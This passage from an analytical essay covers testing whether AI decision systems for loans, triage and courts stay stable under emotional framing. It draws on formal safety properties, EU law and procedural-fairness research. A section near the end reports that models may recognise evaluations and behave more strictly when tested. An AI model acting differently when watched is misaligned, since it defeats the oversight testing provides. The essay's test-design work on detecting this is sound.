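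Districts with more judges in the first group also resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, where about a fifth of judges had the tool and the training, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. The rate of appeals changed by less than 1% and, if anything, fell. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of individual judges because it compares whole districts before and after the first wave of training. Participation was voluntary, so districts with many trained judges may have differed in other ways, although they looked similar at the start. A stable appeal rate is limited evidence of good decisions, because people may accept a wrong ruling when an appeal costs too much. It was too early to count how many rulings higher courts had reversed.

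The records of judges' prompts are more useful for tracing the path from output to decision. Nearly 60% of prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had already reached a conclusion and wanted help with the text. In the remaining fifth, the judge delegated more substantial work, such as assessing the right decision or writing an order with little guidance.

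The model's stability would matter most in those delegated tasks, since in the others the judge may have reached a decision before opening the program. But even in the delegated tasks, the judge describes the case. JudgeGPT's standing instructions are to rely on the information the judge provides, along with Pakistani law and the retrieved cases. If a judge describes one party as a desperate widow and the other as an evasive landlord, that wording becomes part of the input.

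Mehmood and colleagues looked for changes in how judges wrote about women and religion in their opinions and found little evidence of any. They did not measure whether judges who had the tool became more or less responsive to a sympathetic party. None of the studies from the Netherlands, Virginia, Kentucky or the US city with the bail algorithm varied the emotional content of a case. The fourth premise is therefore untested in the form the argument needs. The studies do show that officials often depart from advice, and that their departures can depend on factors the advice was supposed to make irrelevant.

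### One model at many institutions

If an institution solved this problem by following its model every time, its decisions and its mistakes would be as stable as the model's. Noise has one advantage for applicants, because someone wrongly refused by one lender may succeed at the next, but that advantage disappears if all the lenders use the same model.

The table compares two hypothetical cases in which 100,000 qualified applicants each apply to five lenders, and each lender wrongly refuses 10% of them. In one case the lenders' errors are independent, and in the other the lenders share one model.

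| | Independent errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals in total | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Applicants refused at least once | 40,951 | 10,000 |
| Applicants refused by all five | 1 | 10,000 |

If the lenders' errors are independent, the chance that all five wrongly refuse the same applicant is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, compared with 10% if they share a model. Sharing a model leaves each lender's accuracy unchanged and spares most applicants any wrongful refusal, but all five lenders refuse the same 10,000 people, who cannot get a loan anywhere.

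Real lenders' errors were never fully independent, because lenders rely on the same credit records. If half of each lender's wrongful refusals came from mistakes in those records, about 5% of applicants would already be wrongly refused by every lender. Moving to one model would then double that share, a serious increase, but far smaller than the ten-thousandfold increase in the table.

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision by one company does not necessarily wrong the person it affects. In their view, the moral problem arises when the same arbitrary pattern excludes that person from a large part of an important field, such as employment or credit.

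Sharing a model can also harm the institutions that use it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyses two firms that hire from the same pool, each using either its own imperfect judgement or a more accurate shared algorithm. It proves that both firms may choose the algorithm and make worse hires overall than if both had relied on their own judgement. When the firms rank candidates independently, one may spot a good candidate whom the other has underrated, but when they share a ranking, both underrate the same candidates.

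In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed measuring this effect by dividing the observed rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if errors were independent. In the table, this ratio is 10% ÷ 0.001%, or 10,000. In the paper's experiments, sharing training data reliably made systems fail the same people more often, while sharing an underlying model had less consistent effects.

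Models bought from different companies may still make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Institutions should therefore compare models' errors as well as their decisions, because two models can agree on every clear-cut case and still differ when a relevant fact changes, as Grok and DeepSeek did in Chun and Elkins's tests.

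Emotional accounts add to the concern, because if a shared model discards an applicant's explanation that the missed payments date from a hospital stay, all five lenders discard it. Five loan officers would have been less consistent, but at least one might have considered the explanation properly.

### What the law requires around the model

The EU's AI Act classifies many of the uses discussed here as high-risk, including credit scoring, emergency triage, decisions on public benefits, the assessment of students and help for judges in applying the law. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, which includes resilience to errors and inconsistencies that arise when they interact with people. The article does not mention emotional framing, but a developer could reasonably treat unwanted drift as a failure of robustness.

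Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the institution using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act is less explicit about officials who selectively override good advice. An institution could give its staff full power to override the system and still have the 6-point drift in the earlier example.

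The Act originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If an institution makes such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, that person has the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. These rules can apply even if a human signs off on the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing an automated credit score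 can itself be a solely automated decision if lenders "draw strongly" on it.

The right to express a point of view makes the applicant's story part of the process but does not determine how much weight it should get. As with the US duty to consider an applicant's explanation, a lender could read the hardship letter and still refuse the loan, but it could not easily claim to have respected the right if its model filtered out the letter first.

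In the United States, the closest counterpart for government decisions comes from the Constitution. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before ending their payments. The Court considered written submissions unrealistic for most recipients, who lacked the education to write effectively. This concern is close to the worry that decisions may favour people who write moving letters, but the Court addressed it by requiring officials to let recipients state their case orally.

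Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court did not require such a hearing before the government stopped disability benefits. One reason was that those decisions rested largely on standard medical reports, so there was less to gain from hearing the person first. The more a decision depends on credibility or individual circumstances, the stronger the case for a hearing. Private lenders have no such constitutional duty, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally requires them to notify applicants of a refusal within 30 days and either give the specific reasons or explain how to request them.

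### Being heard and still losing

A hearing can matter to people even if it does not change the result. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about the law and their dealings with the police and courts, then interviewed 804 of them again a year later. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he reported that people's views of these authorities depended heavily on whether they thought the procedures were fair, and less on whether they had won. To them, a fair procedure included a chance to give their side, a neutral decision-maker and respectful treatment.

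In 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether people want to speak only because they hope to influence the decision. Of 179 students given a task, some could comment on the target before the experimenter set it, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand considered the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late still considered it fairer than those who never spoke did.

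Tyler's 1987 study of people who had been to court or dealt with the police found that having a say made the procedure seem fairer even to those who thought they had little influence on the decision. This held only if they believed that the authority had considered what they said. A model that filters out applicants' stories is therefore a risky choice for an institution that wants people to accept its refusals. Applicants who learn that nobody considered their letter may feel that they had no say, even if the letter could not have changed the answer.

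Most of this research concerns human authorities, so its findings may not hold when people know that software made or drafted the decision. It also measures whether people feel fairly treated, and an institution can make them feel that way without treating them fairly. For example, a language model can easily write a warm paragraph that repeats details from a person's letter and implies that somebody considered them carefully.

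An honest refusal would acknowledge the applicant's account and explain what the institution did with it. The mortgage lender could write: "You told us that your current home is unsafe. Our lending rules do not allow us to count this, and your credit score is below the minimum of 680. If your credit record contains a mistake, please send us the details, and a member of staff will review your application." The decision would be the same as for an applicant who sent no letter, but the promise of a staff review would be true only if an employee read the reply.

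## What a safety requirement would have to say, and how to test it

A lender that promises applicants stable decisions has to state the promise precisely enough for someone else to check it. The exact definition of "safety property" in computer science is a good starting point. Stability under emotional framing fits that definition only with some adjustment, and it is only part of what the lender should promise.

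### Something that must never happen

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished two kinds of claim about programs. A safety property is a claim that something will not happen, and a liveness property is a claim that something must happen. In Lamport's example, two processes share a buffer, which has room for a fixed number of messages. The safety property is that one process never adds a message to a full buffer and the other never removes one from an empty buffer. A liveness property would be that a message eventually gets through.

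Lamport proves the safety property by showing that the buffer starts within its limits and that no step of either process can take it outside them. Nobody can yet write such a proof for a large language model reading a hardship letter, so evidence about its decisions has to come from tests.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) draws on later work that made the idea more exact. The "bad thing" must be one that an observer can detect in a finite time and that no later event can undo. For the mortgage lender, "the system never approves an applicant whose score is below 680" is a safety property, because a single approval of an applicant with a score of 672 proves a violation.

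Stability, by contrast, cannot be judged from a single decision. If the system refuses an applicant who sent a hardship letter, nobody can tell from that file alone whether the letter made a difference, because that depends on what the system would have done with a neutral letter.

### Comparing two runs

Researchers in computer security met the same problem decades ago. Suppose a military computer serves some users with security clearance and some without, and its owners want to be sure that the second group learns nothing from what the first group does. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, called this condition non-interference. To check it, one takes a sequence of commands, deletes those of the cleared users and runs the rest again. The other users must see exactly the same output:

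output to *u* after *w* = output to *u* after *p*(*w*)

Here *w* is the full sequence of commands, *u* is any user without clearance, and *p*(*w*) is what remains after the deletion. According to SRI, the research institute where Goguen and Meseguer worked, the idea became a formal basis for military security policies.

Stability has the same structure, with emotional content in place of the cleared users' commands and the decision in place of the output. Clarkson and Schneider call conditions of this type hyperproperties, because they apply to the whole set of a system's possible runs and not to each run separately. They call a condition 2-safety if two runs are always enough to prove a violation. They show that a 2-safety condition becomes an ordinary safety property when two copies of the system run side by side and are treated as one larger system. The lender could give one copy the file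 with the emotional letter and the other the file with the neutral letter, and the bad thing would be the two copies producing different decisions.

This works neatly only if a model always gives the same answer to the same file. Language models often don't, so Chun and Elkins define stability in terms of probabilities. A model that wrongly approves 2% of applicants at random, whatever they write, meets their definition, even though its answers to the two copies will occasionally differ.

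Another problem with a limit on average drift is that it isn't a safety property, even in the extended sense. Clarkson and Schneider make this point about a limit on a system's average response time. However slow the observed runs have been, enough fast ones could still bring the average down. Similarly, a finite number of swayed decisions can make it very unlikely that long-run drift is below three points, but can't rule it out. A lender that limits its average drift has set a service target, which is weaker than a guarantee to each applicant.

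### Why stability alone is not enough

Stability isn't sufficient for safety. A program that refuses every application is perfectly stable, with a drift, flip rate and entropy of zero. It would be right in six of Chun and Elkins's nine main cases, where the correct decision is to refuse the applicant or make the patient wait, but it would leave a patient with a blood oxygen level of 89% in the waiting room.

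Other safety properties have the same weakness. For example, a program that does nothing satisfies the requirement never to add a message to a full buffer. Lamport later described safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do. A lift that stays on the ground floor with its doors open is useless but injures nobody. Institutions rarely have such a harmless default, because refusing a benefit or delaying treatment can hurt people as badly as a wrongful approval.

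Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, would object to calling any model safe by itself. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2012) writes, "Safety is a system property, not a component property." *System safety engineering* (2014) discusses the book and explains her view that accidents rarely result from the failure of one component. They usually involve several components that interact in ways nobody intended. Software can meet its specification and still contribute to an accident, because the specification may be wrong or omit a situation that arises in practice.

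*Safety III* (2026) applies this approach to healthcare. It counts procedures and protocols as engineered components, like pacemakers and other devices, and argues that the healthcare system as a whole also needs to be designed. By that reasoning, a triage rule that leaves out how alarmed a parent is has a design fault, no matter how reliably a model applies it.

Under Leveson's view, a hospital can still require its model to be stable, just as an aircraft maker requires a sensor to be accurate. Meeting the requirement contributes to safety only if the rest of the system uses the component properly.

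### A requirement in three parts

To write such a requirement, an institution first has to divide each narrative into two parts. Let *e* stand for the evidence, meaning everything in the narrative that the rules allow to count. This includes personal circumstances if the rules provide for hardship. Let *m* stand for the rest, which is mainly emotional content, and *x* for the structured case facts. The system can approve, refuse or refer a file to a person. A defensible requirement would then read:

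1. If only *m* changes, the outcome must not change. Across a defined class of cases, the rate of each outcome may differ by no more than a margin fixed in advance.
2. If *x* or *e* changes so that the rules require a different decision, the outcome must change accordingly.
3. If nobody can reliably separate *e* from *m*, or if the rules give discretion, the system must refer the file to a person with authority to decide it.

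The program that refuses everyone fails the second condition. A system could still get around the first two conditions by treating nearly every file as impossible to separate and referring it to a human officer, so the institution also has to measure and limit referrals. Referrals count as outcomes under the first condition because they can be an advantage. If tearful applicants reach a human officer more often than composed applicants with the same evidence, emotion has affected how the institution treats them.

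In the mortgage case, a letter that describes only unsafe housing contains no evidence under the lender's rules. The system must refuse the applicant with a score of 672 however vivid the letter is, and approve the same applicant if the score turns out to be 700. A letter that attributes the missed payments to a hospital stay contains evidence, but weighing it takes judgement, so an underwriter should review that file.

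The alarmed parent is a harder case because the alarm is some evidence of illness, as the Melbourne hospital found, so the hospital can't simply assign it to *m*. If a mother reports that her son didn't recognise her, the system must treat this as new confusion, whether or not she is crying. If she is frightened but can't say why, a clinician should look at the child. Under the first condition, the response still must not depend on how fluently a parent reports the worry.

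In a capital case, the choice of sentence falls entirely under the third condition, because the law requires the sentencer to be free to weigh the defendant's background. No stability test could qualify a model to make that choice. A model might still summarise records for the court, and the first two conditions could then apply to the summary. If a witness says that the defendant's father beat him, the summary should include this whether the witness was calm or in tears, but it should change if another witness describes a head injury.

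### Who may draw the line

Sorting a narrative into evidence and emotion is only partly a technical task. Goguen and Meseguer described four stages in securing a system: finding out what a community needs, stating those needs as a formal requirement, modelling the system, and verifying that the model meets the requirement. They wrote that only the last stage is purely mathematical. They also complained that most work on computer security had ignored the social settings where people use the systems.

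The company that built the model probably knows little about a particular hospital's or lender's duties. The institution knows its own rules but may benefit from a narrow definition of evidence, because its staff would have fewer explanations to read. Legislators and courts have already settled part of what counts as evidence, for example by requiring lenders to consider certain explanations of a misleading credit history, and an institution can't change that part. Applicants and patients often know best what official forms leave out. The model shouldn't decide what counts as evidence unsupervised, since a moving letter could influence that judgment as well as the final decision.

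The institution would do well to draft the division, have lawyers, practitioners and representatives of the affected people review it, and publish it before testing begins. To measure how clear the division is, the institution could have two reviewers separately mark each sentence in a sample of real letters as evidence, emotional content or both. If they often disagree about a certain kind of letter, the system should refer letters of that kind to a person.

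Chun and Elkins made a similar check on their benchmark. Each independently verified the correct decisions, and they agreed on every one. But they had written the cases to be clear, so reviewers of real letters would probably agree less often.

### Building the test

The best material for a test is the institution's own past files, with identifying details removed. For each file, an editor writes two versions of the narrative, one plain and one emotional, that make the same factual claims. Other people, who don't know which result the institution hopes for, check that the facts match and rate how moving each version is.

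Two further comparisons help interpret any changes. Running some files twice unchanged shows how often decisions change by chance. Rewording some plain narratives without adding emotion, as in the FRAGILE benchmark, shows the effect of wording alone. In that benchmark, Hwang and colleagues also presented each choice again with the labels of the two options swapped, in case a model favoured one label or position.

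Recording only the most common decision can hide a large change. Suppose a model refuses a file 95% of the time with the plain letter and 55% of the time with the emotional one. Refusal is the most common decision in both cases, but the chance of approval rises from 5% to 45%. Hwang and colleagues measured such changes by adding the absolute differences in probability for the two options. Here the total is 0.4 + 0.4, or 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 2.

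The institution should set its margin before anyone sees the results and base it on the harm a shift would cause. A hospital might tolerate a smaller shift towards making patients wait than towards seeing them early.

A test needs to report results for borderline cases separately. Suppose 10% of a lender's files are borderline, and emotional letters raise the approval rate among them by 20 percentage points but don't affect the other files. The overall approval rate then rises by only 2 points, so the lender would pass a test that allows a three-point change, despite the large effect on borderline cases.

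Chun and Elkins gave their models each file in a single message. They argue that institutions mostly process loans, triage queues and appeals this way, and that the sycophancy seen in long conversations involves forming opinions, not applying rules. This is a fair defence for a model that works through a stack of files, but it doesn't cover a chatbot that applicants can plead with. A test for such a chatbot should include conversations in which the applicant responds to a refusal with increasingly emotional pleas but adds no new facts.

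All of their prompts were in English. An institution that receives letters in Spanish or Arabic should test pairs written by native speakers, because a literal translation can weaken or exaggerate the emotion. It should also check that the same file gets the same decision in each language.

The institution has to repeat the test whenever the model, its instructions or the rules change. An update can cause instability even if the old version might have made every one of the new decisions. Clarkson and Schneider illustrate this with a program that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If a programmer restricts it to outputting the secret bit, the program reveals the secret. Similarly, a model might approve some borderline files and refuse others, regardless of the letter. If an update makes it approve every borderline file with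 an emotional letter and refuse the rest, the letter decides the outcome.

An institution may not control when its model changes. Chun and Elkins had to use substitutes for some models in their test of stronger narratives because providers had replaced or moved the originals. A contract should therefore fix the model version or require the provider to announce changes early enough for a retest.

### How many cases a test needs

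Suppose that a lender's model approves 33.8% of the test files, the baseline rate in one of Chun and Elkins's experiments. The lender wants to show that emotional narratives shift this rate by less than three percentage points in either direction. A standard method uses two tests, one to rule out a rise of three points or more and one to rule out a fall of that size. If each test has a 5% risk of a false pass and the true shift is zero, the number of cases needed in each condition is approximately

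*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / δ²

where *p* is the approval rate and δ is the margin. The value of *z*₁ is 1.645, which corresponds to the 5% risk. The value of *z*₂ is 1.282, which gives an 80% chance of passing both tests. The result is

*n* = 2 × 0.338 × 0.662 × 8.56 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 4,260

With a margin of three percentage points, the lender needs 4,260 independent cases in each condition. Repeated answers about the same few applicants don't count as independent cases. A one-point margin would require nine times as many cases, or about 38,300. If emotional letters shifted the approval rate by one point, which the three-point margin permits, the lender would need about 6,900 cases per condition for an 80% chance of passing.

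Using the same files in both conditions can reduce these numbers considerably, because differences between applicants then cancel out. The number of matched pairs depends on the flip rate, *r*:

*n* = *r*(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / δ²

With a flip rate of 12.5%, the lender would need about 1,190 pairs. With the 2.9% that Chun and Elkins found in their main run, it would need about 280, although the formula is only rough when flips are so rare. The lender won't know the flip rate in advance, so 4,260 pairs is a cautious figure for planning. The lender also needs enough cases in each group it wants to draw a separate conclusion about, such as borderline files or letters in Spanish.

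The fees for running the model are likely to be a small part of the cost. If writing and checking one pair of narratives takes 20 minutes, 1,190 pairs take about 400 hours and 4,260 pairs take 1,420 hours.

The lender also has to test the second condition, that decisions change when the evidence does. If a system passes 300 independent checks without a failure, the lender can be about 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 1%. The models in Chun and Elkins's main run failed almost 18% of such checks, far above that limit.

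### Consistency, and models that recognise a test

A system can have a high average score and still handle some cases erratically. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in groups of four closely related questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and related questions, their average fell to 85.8%.

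Some of this drop is arithmetic, since a system that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The drop may also overstate the problem for loan files, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Still, a lender should report how many files its system decides correctly in every version and on every repeat, as well as the average drift.

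A model may also apply the rules more strictly if it detects that it is being tested than it would in everyday use. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was under evaluation. Chun and Elkins's main prompt labelled the story "INADMISSIBLE NARRATIVE", a strong clue to what the test measures. They didn't check whether their models detected the test, so their results can't show whether detection affected the models' behaviour.

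Real files in their usual format are harder for a model to recognise as a test, especially if the institution mixes them with its daily work. The institution could also run every incoming file twice, once with the original letter and once with a plain rewrite that keeps the facts, and refer the file to a person if the outcomes differ. This would make Clarkson and Schneider's comparison of two copies a permanent safeguard. The person can find out whether the emotion swayed the model or the rewrite lost a fact, since either might cause a disagreement. The safeguard does not help an applicant whom the model wrongly refuses both times.

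### Using the results in a safety case

In industries such as nuclear power, operators set out a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Each claim in the argument needs evidence, and a good safety case also identifies what would prove the claim wrong. For the mortgage lender, the main claims might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence for it | What would undermine it |
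|---|---|---|
| The rules are fair and recognise the right evidence | Legal review, consultation with applicants, agreement between reviewers | A group of applicants whose relevant evidence never counts |
| Emotional content does not change the model's outcomes | Drift within the margin on matched real files | Drift on borderline files, or signs that the model recognised the test |
| Decisive evidence does change them | Checks in which a relevant fact changes | Failures when the new evidence is a document, not a number |
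| Uncertain cases reach a person | Staff review of a sample of files that the model did not refer | Explanations that nobody considered |
| Staff do not bring the drift back | Override rates after emotional and neutral letters | More overrides after emotional letters, without a reason that the rules allow |

A vendor that reports near-zero drift on a benchmark has provided evidence only for the second claim, and that evidence comes from other people's cases. The lender has to gather most of the remaining evidence itself, because it depends on the lender's own rules, applicants and staff.

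The results can also determine how the lender uses the model. Suppose tests show that drift is within the margin for applicants who send no explanation of their credit history, but is six points for those who do. The safety case could then support letting the model draft decisions for the first group while underwriters decide every application in the second. If the vendor replaced the model, underwriters would have to decide the first group's applications too until the lender had repeated the tests.
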